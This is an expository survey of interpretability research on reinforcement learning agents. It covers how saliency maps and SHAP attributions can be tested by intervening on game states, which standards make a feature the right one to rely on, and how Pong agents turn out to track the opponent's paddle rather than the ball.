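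The maps produced by the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues depended surprisingly little on the network's output layer, much less than maps from a similar method that covers patches of the screen. The output layer turns the network's internal activity into a value for each action, so a map that barely depends on it can't show much about why the agent preferred one action to another. Huber and colleagues proposed a modification to fix this.

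This test only exposes methods that don't work at all, so a map can pass it and still be inaccurate. Huber and colleagues therefore added another test, in which they hid the whole screen and uncovered it 84 pixels at a time, starting with the pixels the map ranked highest. If the ranking is right, the agent's support for its original action should recover quickly. The result can depend on what covers the hidden pixels, so they ran the test with black and with random noise.

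### Turning claims into experiments

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen reviewed what researchers had concluded from saliency maps of game-playing agents. They searched 90 papers and found 46 claims in 11 of them. All 46 treated the bright regions as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only 3 came with further experimental evidence. Some claims would have been hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

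Atrey and colleagues recommend writing each claim in a form that an experiment could refute: if a certain object is salient, the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. They test the claim by changing the state of the game and letting the game draw the new screen. Moving an enemy this way produces a normal screen with the enemy somewhere else, whereas blurring or masking pixels can produce images that the game would never display. They tested three claims this way, about agents in two games.

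The best-known example comes from Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Good agents often open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can bounce along the top. The tunnel lights up on saliency maps, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the saliency should follow the tunnel when all the bricks are shifted sideways. Instead, it weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well didn't restore the original saliency pattern.

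This refutes the general claim, but the saliency map may still have been accurate. An agent that had learned to exploit a tunnel only in its usual place would produce this kind of uneven saliency. Testing this explanation would require measuring where the agent sends the ball after the bricks move, as well as where the map shows high saliency.

In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure. To test whether the agent used the score to guide its route, Atrey and colleagues reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. Every change altered the reward the agent collected, usually because the agent died early, so the display did influence its play. Yet the score's saliency stayed close to its original pattern throughout. For one type of saliency map,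 the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was only 0.04 to 0.27. The maps had identified an input that mattered, but their brightness gave little indication of how much changing it would harm the agent's play.

The last claim was that Amidar agents learn to watch for nearby enemies, because enemies seemed brighter in the saliency maps when they were close. During ordinary play, saliency measured with the blur method did fall slightly with distance, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32 for the five enemies. But when the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, with no consistent direction. Distance therefore probably didn't cause the original pattern.

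None of the three claims held up as stated, and Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses but not confirm them. Three claims about agents of a single design can't show how often such claims fail in general. Few larger studies have followed. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers still use the maps mainly for exploration, and identifies only two studies that had moved towards analysing them systematically and quantitatively.

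### Grass and sand

The same kind of experiment works without a saliency map. In the DeepMind technical report *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) put agents in a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the end of one arm. The floor was either grass or sand. Agent A had trained only in mazes with sand and a pill on the left, or grass and a pill on the right. Agent B had trained with all four combinations of floor and pill position.

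At the traffic junction, a patient observer could have learned which cue the agent followed from the rare moments when the light and the car ahead called for different actions. In the mazes that A knew, however, following the pill and following the floor always led to the same turn, so observation alone could not distinguish them. The researchers therefore switched the pill's location at random while leaving the floor as it was. They estimated the probabilities from 1,000 runs.

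| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Watching: goes left when the pill is on the left | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Watching: goes right when the pill is on the right | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Intervening: goes left when the pill is put on the left | 53.6% | 99.6% |
| Intervening: goes right when the pill is put on the right | 47.3% | 99.6% |

Agent A found the pill only about half the time once the floor no longer indicated the pill's location, although it had looked competent before. Changing the floor confirmed that A was relying on it, since the floor alone determined A's turn in about 99% of runs, while B's turns stayed close to an even split.

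Two formulas show why watching and intervening give different answers. In each, the sum covers the two types of floor, and "do" marks something the experimenter forces:

P(left | pill left) = Σ P(left | floor, pill left) × P(floor | pill left)

P(left | do(pill left)) = Σ P(left | floor, pill left) × P(floor)

Suppose an agent always goes left on sand and right on grass. In the mazes it has encountered, a pill on the left always comes with sand, so the first formula gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. After the intervention, half the mazes with a pill on the left have sand and half have grass, so the second gives 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½. The results differ because only the second formula gives weight to the agent's behaviour on grass with a pill on the left. The original mazes never contain that combination, so someone has to create it.

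Strictly applied, the requirement that training cover the altered inputs would rule out this experiment, because A never trained in such a maze. But A could easily encounter such a maze in use, so an inspector needs to know that it fails there.

Déletang and colleagues point out that moving the pill shows that A isn't following it, but not what A follows instead. To find that out, someone had to think of testing the floor. An attribution can help by suggesting inputs to test, which may be hard to guess in a complicated environment.

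The input an agent relies on is sometimes easy to overlook. An agent that seems to remember something may be storing the information in its surroundings, for example by standing in a particular spot. Déletang and colleagues propose moving the agent partway through a run. If it was using its position as a reminder, it will make mistakes, but if it holds the information in internal memory, it should still act correctly.

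### Do the important inputs affect the score?

Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues, in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, ran a larger check on six control tasks, one with a lunar lander and five with simulated robots. They applied SHAP, a widely used software framework that approximates Shapley values. The version they chose replaces hidden features with values from stored observations, regardless of the values of the visible ones.

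They calculated each input's importance as the average size of its SHAP values over many moments and all the agent's actions. Then they hid one input at a time from the agent by fixing it at its average value, and recorded the agent's score over 100 episodes. If the score depends most on the inputs that SHAP ranks highest, the correlation between an input's importance and the score without it should be close to −1.

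| Task | Inputs | Correlation between importance and score after blinding |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | −0.91 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | −0.83 |
| Walker2d | 17 | −0.69 |
| Ant | 27 | −0.56 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | −0.53 |
| Hopper | 11 | −0.04 |

The agreement is close in some cases and nonexistent in others. Approximation error doesn't seem to explain the mismatches, because SHAP values from as few as five stored observations were already fairly close to those from 1,000. Engelhardt and colleagues watched recordings of the worst cases, in which the agent's score collapsed after it lost an input of low importance. They saw that the robots had fallen over or reached a position that ended the episode. They suspect that such mismatches are more likely in tasks where a sudden failure is irreversible, such as Hopper, where the robot can fall down, than in tasks such as Swimmer, where it can't.

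SHAP measured how far each input moved the robot's joints, while the blinding test measured reward, so these results don't show that SHAP was wrong about what drove the actions. Beechey and colleagues would call the first an explanation of behaviour and the second an explanation of an outcome. A tiny movement at the wrong moment can tip a robot over, so an inspector can't assume that an input with a low SHAP value is safe to lose.

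Average scores can also hide what happens. When the Swimmer lost the input for its front segment's angle, it could still sense how fast the segment was turning but had to guess which side the segment was on. It swam well if it guessed correctly and came to a standstill otherwise, so its average score matched neither outcome.

Testing one input at a time can also miss inputs that substitute for each other. Engelhardt and colleagues found that removing several inputs together often made an agent fail completely, even if it could manage without any one of them. Similarly, the cautious driving policy waits for either a red light or a stopped car, so when both are present, removing only one doesn't change its decision.

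### Removing inputs and retraining

The trained Hopper agent collapsed no matter which input it lost. Engelhardt and colleagues then trained new Hopper agents that each lacked one input from the start. For 8 of the 11 inputs, the new agent scored roughly 3,000 or more, compared with 3,660 for an agent with all of them. The original agent therefore depended on inputs that the task doesn't strictly require. Removing an input from a trained agent tests whether that agent uses it, which retraining can't show because a new agent may learn to do without it.

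In *Explainable AI-aided Feature Selection and Model Reduction for DRL-based V2X Resource Allocation*, Khan, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) combined the two in a simulated vehicle network. Each agent manages a radio link between two vehicles, choosing a frequency band and a transmission power based on measurements of signal strength and interference. The researchers ranked these inputs by SHAP value and averaged the rankings over all the agents. They masked the lowest-ranked input, then the lowest two, and so on until performance changed by more than a set threshold. They then discarded the inputs that had made no significant difference and retrained the agents once on the rest.

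With four vehicle pairs, the retrained agents used 19 of the original 24 inputs and reached about 97% of the original training performance. With eight pairs, they used 58 of 80 and achieved higher data rates than the originals on most links. The smaller networks had 35% and 46% fewer parameters, respectively. Raising the threshold in the four-pair network removed about 38% of the inputs and lowered performance, so the ranking had placed some useful inputs fairly near the bottom.

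This is good evidence that the agents can manage with less information, but weaker evidence that SHAP ranked the inputs correctly. Khan and colleagues didn't compare their choice of inputs with a random one. Measurements of the same radio environment may overlap, so the agents might do equally well whichever five of the 24 were removed. They also didn't test removing the highest-ranked inputs, which should reduce performance far more if the ranking is right. In the terms used in Sarpong and Commey's survey, they tested sufficiency (how little the output drops when only the top features remain) but not comprehensiveness (how much it drops when the top features are removed).

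Retraining also makes the result harder to interpret, because the new agents may have learned to get the same information from other inputs. The masking step is more informative about the original agents because it changed their inputs without changing their policies.

### Matching actions or matching rewards

So far, the tests have treated an input as important if it changes the agent's action or its score. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that most attribution methods use the wrong one of these two criteria. These methods search for the features an agent needs to produce the same action, but training rewards the agent for results, and the particular action may not matter.

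A car that moves left by 0.12 to avoid an oncoming vehicle is doing the same thing, for the same reward, as one that moves left by 0.15. A method that has to reproduce 0.12 exactly may highlight details that affect only the last few hundredths. Conversely, an agent that must catch one ball and an agent that must avoid another may both move right from the same position for different reasons, but an explanation that only matches the action could be the same for both.

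Yang and colleagues therefore train a second network to produce a mask over the image, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The agent acts once on the full image, for reward r, and once on the masked image, for reward r′. Training looks for the mask that maximises

−(r − r′)² − α × (sum of the mask values)

The first term favours masks that leave the reward unchanged, the second favours masks that reveal as little as possible, and α sets the balance between them. The environment usually doesn't provide a gradient for its rewards, so the second network also has to learn by reinforcement.

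The researchers tested this on an agent that drives in a simulator called Duckietown, where the road has white lines on the left and right and a yellow line in the middle. A method based on matching actions highlighted all three lines. The reward-based method highlighted almost only the right line, but switched to the left line when no other was in view. The researchers then removed each line in turn. The agent's score stayed about the same without the yellow line, fell slightly without the left line and fell sharply without the right one. They concluded that the attention to the yellow line was redundant.

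That conclusion is well supported for the score, because it rests on an intervention. But another experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that the yellow line did influence the agent's steering. They measured how closely the agent's actions on masked images matched its actions on full ones. The match got worse when they removed the yellow line and better when they added two more. They call this a kind of overfitting to exact actions, but the yellow line still matters to someone who wants to know which inputs drove the steering, even if it never lowered the agent's score.

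They also retrained the agent on roads without a yellow line and found that the action-based method still highlighted a yellow line. A network can respond to an object it never saw in training, perhaps because a yellow line looks much like a white one, so they were too quick to conclude that the line obviously had nothing to do with this agent's decisions. They could have settled this by showing the retrained agent the same road with and without the line and comparing its steering.

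Interventions can also distinguish the two agents in the two-ball example by their actions alone. Both move right in the original scene, but they should react differently when one ball is removed. Removing the ball on the right takes away the catcher's reason to move right, and removing the ball on the left takes away the avoider's.

Matching rewards can also miss the cause of a decision. At the junction with two equally long routes, the best reward-based mask would hide the road sign, even though the sign determines the turn. Yang and colleagues accept that the features found by matching actions help people predict what an agent will do, and they describe their own features as closer to a "safety boundary" of what the agent needs to perform well. Measuring actions is therefore the better way to find out why an agent took a particular action, while measuring rewards is better for finding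 which inputs its performance depends on.

Comparing agents' scores on masked images doesn't clearly show which attribution method is best. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that saw only the masked image scored 2,802 with the reward-based mask, 2,755 with the action-based mask and 1,741 with the blur method. The first two scores are close, and both of those methods had an advantage over blurring because training had optimised their masks to keep the agent working.

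### From attribution to test

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to test explanations before giving them to people. They had a language model explain the decisions of three agents in Crafter, an open-world game. Training had rewarded one agent for finding diamonds and another for hoarding items, and had penalised the third for attacking monsters. The language model used SHAP and other tools to draft an explanation, split the draft into claims, and tested the doubtful ones by editing the state of the game. If one claim was that an agent had made a stone pickaxe to gather iron, for example, the model could remove the iron and check whether the agent still made the pickaxe. It kept the claims that passed, dropped or rewrote those that failed, and left out or hedged those it couldn't settle.

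To score each explanation, a language model used it to make five predictions about what the agent would do in edited states, and the researchers ran the agent to check them. For tested explanations, 46% of the predictions were correct, compared with 17% for untested ones. Asking the model that wrote the explanation to reflect on its draft, without testing, raised the figure only to 18%. The untested explanations were just as fluent, so a reader could not have told from the writing that they were worse for predicting the agent's behavior. Kim and colleagues caution that the percentage is useful for comparing methods but isn't the share of true statements in an explanation, because each explanation leads to its own set of predictions.

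A person can follow much the same procedure by hand. At the traffic junction, it would go like this:

1. Attribute the decision to its inputs, and note which output the method explained and how it filled in hidden features. Suppose the vehicle goes, and the method gives the green light almost as much credit as the moving car ahead.
2. State a hypothesis that the agent's behaviour could refute. "The vehicle goes because the light is green" predicts that it will wait if the light turns red while the car ahead keeps moving.
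3. Intervene on that feature in the environment, leave the others alone, and let the agent act. Then do the same with the car ahead, and with both together in case either one is enough to determine the action.
4. Compare the agent's action with the prediction, and record any change in its score separately. If the vehicle drives through the red light and waits only when the car ahead stops, it is following the car, and the credit for the light was misleading.

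## What makes a feature the right one to rely on?

An inspector who has shown that a vehicle follows the car ahead still has to decide whether it should. People judge this by several standards, which can lead to different verdicts on the same feature. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) discusses a network that learned to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. The network relied partly on a metal token that technicians place on the patient before the X-ray. Each hospital places the token slightly differently, so its position helped the network estimate how common the disease was at that hospital.

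Someone might object to the token because it has nothing to do with lungs, because it would mislead the network at a fourth hospital, because no doctor would use it, or because a wrong diagnosis could harm a patient. Bell and Wang looked for these objections in 287 papers on misleading correlations. Failure to generalise came up in 44% of the papers, irrelevance to the task in 36%, harm in 28%, and reliance on something a person would not use in 18%. Only 4% used the statistical definition, which depends on whether the correlation is causal.

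Four similar standards apply to agents:

| Standard | A feature is right if | What a judge needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | an optimal policy would use it | the reward, and which variables affect which |
| Stability | its link with success survives changes in the environment | which changes the agent will meet |
| Human practice | people who know the task use it | what those people really use |
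| Permission | a rule allows the agent to use it | the rule, and whether it covers indirect use |

A decision's correct feature set is the set of features it ought to rest on, by whichever standard the judge has chosen. Bell and Wang complain that researchers who call a feature irrelevant rarely define relevance. For an agent, a feature can be defined as relevant if knowing it can help the agent earn more reward.

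### What an optimal policy would use

The most direct test compares the best results an agent could achieve with and without the feature. Suppose the agent at the junction loses 10 points for running a red light and 1 point for waiting, and nothing else affects its score. As before, the light is green half the time and the car ahead matches it 95% of the time.

| The agent sees | Best policy | Average cost per moment |
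|---|---|---|
| light and car ahead | go on green | 0.5 |
| light only | go on green | 0.5 |
| car ahead only | go if the car moves | 0.75 |
| neither | always wait | 1 |

Removing the light raises the cost from 0.5 to 0.75, but removing the car changes nothing. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) calls an observation *material* if losing it lowers the best reward an agent can attain, so of the two, only the light is material here.

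This calculation requires every probability and every cost. Everitt and colleagues also give a test that needs only a drawing of the problem, called an influence diagram. It has a node for the agent's decision, a node for each reward or cost, and a node for every other variable. An arrow shows that one variable affects another, and an arrow into the decision shows that the agent observes that variable before it chooses. The diagram for the junction has five arrows:

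- light → car ahead, because the other driver usually obeys the light
- light → decision
- car ahead → decision
- light → cost
- decision → cost

The test uses a rule called *d-separation*, which determines from the arrows whether one variable can still carry information about another once certain variables are known. We trace every path between the two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and look at each variable along the way. There are three patterns:

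- **Chain** (light → car ahead → its brake lights). Knowing the middle variable blocks the path. If we know that the car has stopped, its brake lights tell us nothing more about the traffic light.
- **Fork** (car ahead ← light → cost). Knowing the middle variable blocks this path too. Once we know the light's colour, the car's movement tells us nothing more about the cost of going.
- **Collider** (light → car ahead ← fallen branch). This path starts out blocked, and knowing the middle variable, or something it affects, opens it. Traffic lights and fallen branches are unrelated, but a car that has stopped at a green light suggests that something is in the road.

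One block is enough to close a path. If every path is closed, the two variables are d-separated, and neither can provide information about the other. An observation X is *nonrequisite* if

X ⊥ (rewards the decision can affect) | the decision and all the other observations

where ⊥ means "is d-separated from" and the line | means "given". The formula leaves out rewards that the decision can't affect, because predicting them doesn't help the agent choose. An observation that fails this condition is requisite, which means that it could still help an optimal decision.

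Four paths lead from the car ahead to the cost:

1. Car ahead → decision → cost. The decision is given, so this chain is closed.
2. Car ahead ← light → cost. The agent sees the light, so this fork is closed.
3. Car ahead → decision ← light → cost. The decision is a collider here, and knowing it opens that part of the path, but knowing the light closes the next part.
4. Car ahead ← light → decision → cost. The light and the decision are both known, and either one is enough to close this path.

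The car's movement is therefore nonrequisite, and would be even if it matched the light 99.9% of the time. The light is requisite because it has a direct arrow to the cost that no other observation can block. If collisions also added to the cost, there would be an arrow from the car ahead to the cost, and both features would be requisite.

The set of features an agent should rely on can be much smaller than the set it sees. *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (Shachter, 2013) gives an example in which a decision-maker knows five variables before the final choice, and one of them makes the other four useless.

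Everitt and colleagues prove that a nonrequisite observation never improves the best attainable reward, whatever the numbers are. But they prove only that a requisite observation would help under some set of numbers. If the agent lost half a point for running a red light and still lost 1 point for waiting, its best policy would be to go every time, so seeing the light would not help even though it is requisite.

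The test requires an accurate diagram, so someone has to know what affects what, although a designer who wrote the reward will already know part of this. The test also doesn't show how much a feature matters. It takes the reward as given, so if the reward is badly chosen, the correct set will be too.

An optimal policy can ignore a nonrequisite feature, but using one need not reduce the reward. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* (Wan, Gorantla and colleagues, 2026) studied the equivalent issue in prediction, using 3,450 artificial tasks with 40 to 1,000 features each. The full set of features contains all the information in the smallest set sufficient for prediction, so the extra features would do no harm with unlimited data. With 1,000 examples per task, they often did harm. Restricting a model to the smallest sufficient set reduced its typical error by 35% for ridge regression,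 which cannot discard features, but by only 2% for LASSO, which discards many by itself.

Wan and colleagues also found that leaving out a needed feature usually does more harm than including a useless one. More data reduces the harm from a useless feature but can't replace missing information. An inspector using the optimality standard should therefore worry more about a requisite feature the agent ignores than about an extra one it uses. This advice, like the theory Wan and colleagues use, assumes that the environment stays as it was in training.

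### When features duplicate each other

A decision can have more than one correct feature set. Suppose the junction has two signals, one on the near side and one on the far side, that always show the same colour. The agent does just as well if one of them is removed, so neither is material by the direct test. If both are removed, the agent has only the car ahead to go by. An inspector who tested the signals separately could wrongly conclude that the agent can do without both.

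*Extending greedy feature selection algorithms to multiple solutions* (Borboudakis and Tsamardinos, 2021) proposes four categories of features for cases where more than one smallest set of features contains everything useful for a prediction. A feature is *indispensable* if it belongs to all of these sets and *replaceable* if it belongs to only some. It is *redundant* if it is informative but belongs to none, and *irrelevant* if it is never informative. For an agent driving through a junction with two matching signals, each signal is replaceable, the movement of the car ahead is redundant and the colour of that car's paint is irrelevant. No feature is indispensable, but the agent needs at least one of the signals.

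The graph test doesn't detect exact copies. If a hidden controller sets both signals, each has a path to the cost through the controller, so both are requisite. The arrows don't show that the copies are perfect, and if either signal sometimes failed, seeing the other would help.

Features can also be interchangeable without being copies. Statnikov and Aliferis (2010), in *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity*, constructed an example in which genes A and C together predict a disease as well as possible, and so do genes B and C. This remains true with unlimited data, even though A can't be calculated exactly from B. Statnikov and Aliferis then searched simulated data modelled on real gene measurements. At every sample size they tried above 4,500, they found between 160 and 644 gene sets that predicted equally well.

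An agent may therefore use a different set of features from the one on an inspector's list and be just as right by the optimality standard. The stability standard can sometimes distinguish between the two sets. In the three-gene example, A is a cause of the disease and B only accompanies it, so predictions based on B would fail if a treatment changed B without changing A.

### Links that survive a change

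*Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* expresses the idea of stability as a condition on a set of features S. The probability of the target, given S, should be the same in every environment:

P₁(target | S) = P₂(target | S) = … = Pₖ(target | S)

Suppose the target is whether the agent may lawfully go. The traffic light is still reliable in a town where drivers ignore the lights, because green still means that the agent may go. A moving car ahead is not reliable there, because it coincides with a green light perhaps only 50% of the time, compared with 95% in the original traffic.

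*Model-based causal feature selection for general response types* (2023) applies this kind of test to hospital records, using the number of other illnesses a patient had to define the environments. A model that predicted survival time from every available feature was not stable across these environments. The method looks for sets of features whose relationship with survival shows no detectable change between environments, and keeps only the features common to all of those sets. The two that remained were the patient's age and whether the patient had cancer.

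Such methods look for causes because causal links tend to be stable, which *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (2024) cites as an advantage. But a link can be stable without being causal. Bell and Wang's example is predicting tides from the brightness of the night sky. The phase of the moon affects both, so the prediction should keep working even though moonlight doesn't move the sea.

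No link survives every possible change, so the standard means little unless researchers specify which changes count. Bell and Wang found that they rarely do. A model may pass when tested on photographs from another city but fail on photographs from another continent.

### What people use

Comparing an agent with human players requires knowing what information the players use, and this is hard to find out because we can't observe their thoughts directly. Eye-tracking shows where players look, but they can also use things they remember or see in their peripheral vision.

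Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to avoid this problem by working from players' actions. They used recordings of four people and trained agents playing six Atari games. For each game, they trained one network to hide most of the screen and another to predict the player's next action from what was left. The parts that stay visible are enough to predict what the player does.

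Predicting people's actions took fewer features than predicting agents' actions. Hiding more of the screen reduced prediction accuracy about twice as much for agents as for people, though the gap varied widely between games. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the agent's map covered most of the cars. The human map covered mainly the chicken while it waited, and the road ahead and nearby cars once it was crossing.

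Krauss and Yairi also measured how well the maps matched where people looked, on a scale where a random map scores 1. Human maps averaged 3.75 and agent maps 3.25, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.065). In Space Invaders, the agent's map matched human gaze better than the human map did. A blob in the middle of the screen averaged 2.92, so part of the match is due to much of the action happening there.

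They then trained new agents that could see only part of the screen and scored them on a scale where 0 matches random play and 1 matches an agent that sees the whole screen.

| What the new agents saw | Average relative score |
|---|---|
| the 16% of features that best predicted human actions | 1.10 |
| mainly the features that the human maps left out | 0.68 |
| the 16% that people were most likely to look at | 0.52 |

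The lead of 1.10 over 1 could be due to chance, but the features that predicted people's actions were clearly more useful than the places where people looked. This is good evidence that the features are sufficient for playing the games, but weaker evidence that people used them, because a feature can predict a player's action just because it occurs alongside whatever the player relied on. Krauss and Yairi acknowledge that players may never have noticed some of the selected features.

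Human practice is still a useful guide. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that agents' saliency maps became more like human gaze during training. The correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.32, and it rose most when the agents' scores rose most. An agent that ignores something every expert watches is therefore worth examining more closely.

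An agent can be right to use something that people don't look at. Guo and colleagues trained some agents to give distant rewards almost the same weight as immediate ones. In Breakout, these agents' saliency maps highlighted the number of lives left, which people rarely look at. People can remember how many lives they have, but an agent that sees only the last few frames has to read the number off the screen. Guo and colleagues conclude that human gaze is sufficient to show that a feature matters, but not necessary.

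Copying human attention too closely can reduce a system's performance. In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026) recorded people's eye movements as they answered questions about charts and crowded pictures. They then trained a model to give written reasons that point to places in an image.

| Training examples | Match with human gaze (bits per fixation) | Correct answers |
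|---|---|---|
| no gaze data | 0.71 | 64.2% |
| a reason for every point people looked at | 1.04 | 55.9% |
| gaze as a guide, with freedom to skip points and add others | 0.84 | 65.3% |

People often look back at something because they have forgotten it, and a model that has the whole image available gains nothing from copying this. The match is based on the places the model mentioned in its reasons, which may not be the places that determined its answers.

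The agents that Krauss and Yairi studied outplayed people on average, so some of their differences from human players may reflect better play. Bell and Wang add that there may be no single human way of seeing to copy, since some findings about visual perception differ substantially between societies. A difference from human practice is therefore a reason to run an intervention, but it isn't enough to show that the agent relied on the wrong feature.

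### What a rule permits

A rule can forbid a feature that an optimal policy would use. Everitt and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a university that predicts applicants' grades and doesn't want to treat them differently based on race or gender. In the example, an applicant's race affects which high school they attend, which affects the quality of their education and therefore their grade. Gender affects none of these. The prediction system sees each applicant's gender and high school.

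Gender is nonrequisite, so the optimality and permission standards agree that the system should ignore it. They can disagree about the high school, which is requisite but makes the prediction depend indirectly on race when used. A rule that only forbids using race as an input would allow this, but a stricter rule would require the prediction to be the same as if the applicant's race had been different. Everitt and colleagues suggest hiding the high school from the system, which satisfies the stricter rule but may make predictions less accurate.

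Whether a feature is acceptable to use sometimes depends on what it is used for. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) compares two universities that both consider which department an applicant has chosen. One uses the choice to fill the right number of places in each department. The other knows that women apply to some departments more often than men, and uses the choice to admit fewer women. Gender affects department choice in the same way at both universities, but only the second has a reason to infer an applicant's gender from it. An outsider may be unable to tell the two apart, but the developer of an automated system at least knows what objective it was trained on.

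For agents that read documents and web pages, permission can also depend on who wrote the text and which part of the action it influences.

### Is a proxy that works a wrong feature?

A proxy is a feature that an agent uses in place of the one that matters. For example, a driving agent uses a proxy if it responds to the car ahead instead of the traffic light. Some may object that there is nothing wrong with using a proxy that works.

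The optimality standard supports this objection when the agent can't observe the quantity it needs to know. Everitt and colleagues describe a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The right amount depends on physical activity, which the system can't measure, so it uses the step count from a fitness tracker as a proxy. Under the graph test, the step count is requisite because it is the best information available. Walking distance estimated from the step count is also a proxy, but it is nonrequisite because it adds no information.

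Restricting models to causal variables can also make their predictions less accurate. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) cites a study by Hardt and Kim that found this, and describes it as a trade-off between understanding and predicting.

A proxy can be worth using even when the agent has a direct signal, if that signal is unreliable. Suppose the vehicle sees the light through a camera that reports the wrong colour 5% of the time, with errors independent of what the car ahead does. If the camera reports green but the car ahead has stopped, the light is equally likely to be red or green. Going would lose 5 points on average and waiting would lose 1, so the vehicle should wait. The car ahead is now requisite because the vehicle no longer knows the light's true colour, which leaves the fork through that colour open.

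The argument against relying on proxies is that they may stop matching what they stand for. The table compares three policies in the original traffic and in the town where drivers ignore the lights, so the car ahead matches the light only half the time. The penalty is still 10 points for running a red light and 1 point for waiting.

| Policy | Average cost, car matches light 95% of the time | Average cost, car matches light 50% of the time |
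|---|---|---|
| go if the camera reports green | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| go if the car ahead moves | 0.75 | 3.00 |
| go only if both agree | 0.56 | 0.88 |

Using the car as a check on the camera gains 0.19 points per moment in ordinary traffic and loses 0.13 in the new town. The check is worthwhile as long as the car matches the light more than about 68% of the time. Replacing the camera with the car gains nothing in ordinary traffic and quadruples the loss in the new town.

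Whether a proxy is acceptable therefore depends on what else the agent could have used and how much the proxy's link to what it stands for might weaken. Knowing why the link exists can help in judging whether it will last. The moon affects both the tides and the night sky everywhere, so moonlight is a fairly safe proxy for the tide. The token in the X-rays was linked to pneumonia only through the habits of technicians at particular hospitals, and those habits could change at any time.

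The original car policy is harder to defend because the agent that follows it can see the light clearly. If agents are penalized only for waiting or running red lights, the car policy loses 0.75 points per moment and the light policy loses 0.5, so a score that included these penalties would reveal that the car policy is worse. With the faulty camera, an agent that follows the camera and an agent that follows the car both lose 0.75, so their scores in ordinary traffic would not show which of them will fail in the new town.

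## Can an agent score well while relying on the wrong feature?

An agent can score well in the Atari game Pong while relying on the wrong feature. Each side moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the first to 21 points wins. An agent's score is its own points minus its opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21. The game controls the opponent, whose paddle follows the ball's height with a slight delay. An agent can therefore infer the ball's height from the opponent's paddle.

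### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) recorded both heights at every tenth frame over 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 0.996 between them.

Delfosse and colleagues discovered the problem because they had built an agent whose decisions a person can read. Its policy is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on named quantities. In Pong, the agent chose its moves from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The ball flickers on the screen, so they suggest that the opponent's paddle may be a steadier guide to the ball's height. As with the car ahead and the faulty camera, such a proxy can be worth using as long as it stays correlated with what it stands in for.

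Saliency maps did not reveal this problem in ordinary agents, which are neural networks that read the screen. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for a competent player, who might watch the opponent's paddle to aim the ball away from it. They correctly showed that the opponent's paddle mattered, but not what the agent used it for.

The researchers then made two altered versions of the game. In one, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. In the other, the opponent is "lazy" and stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. With the opponent hidden, the ordinary and readable agents' average scores fell from 16.4 and 17.2 in normal Pong to about −21, the level of random play.

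*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* reports scores against the lazy opponent for agents that all take the screen as input but differ in their learning algorithm. DQN and its variants C51, M-DQN and i-DQN learn to estimate the reward that follows each action, while PPO and IMPALA adjust the policy directly.

| Player | Normal Pong | Lazy opponent |
|---|---|---|
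| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| People, after a short practice | −15 | −12 |

The lazy opponent provides better evidence than the hidden one. Hiding a paddle produces a screen that never appeared in training, so an agent might fail just because the picture is unfamiliar. The lazy opponent stays on the screen and only stops following the ball. The changed game isn't too hard for these agents either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which agents trained on the changed versions did as well as agents normally do in Pong.

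IMPALA lost only 3 points, so an agent can learn Pong without relying heavily on the opponent's paddle, even though the correlation is always there. A more direct test of the other agents would be to move only the opponent's paddle in a single frame, as researchers did with the pill in the T-maze, and record whether the agent's next move changes.

### Simpler versions of familiar games

The lazy opponent was one of 32 changes to 17 Atari games that *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* used to look for similar failures. The researchers made the changes with HackAtari, a tool they built to overwrite parts of a game's memory while it runs. The agents had trained on the original games, most of them for 200 million frames, and could not learn further during the test. Each agent played each version 30 times. C51 agents were available for only 12 of the games.

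Most of the changes make a game simpler or leave its difficulty about the same. If an agent's score falls in a harder game, the added difficulty may be the cause. That explanation is much weaker when people do as well as before or better in the changed game.

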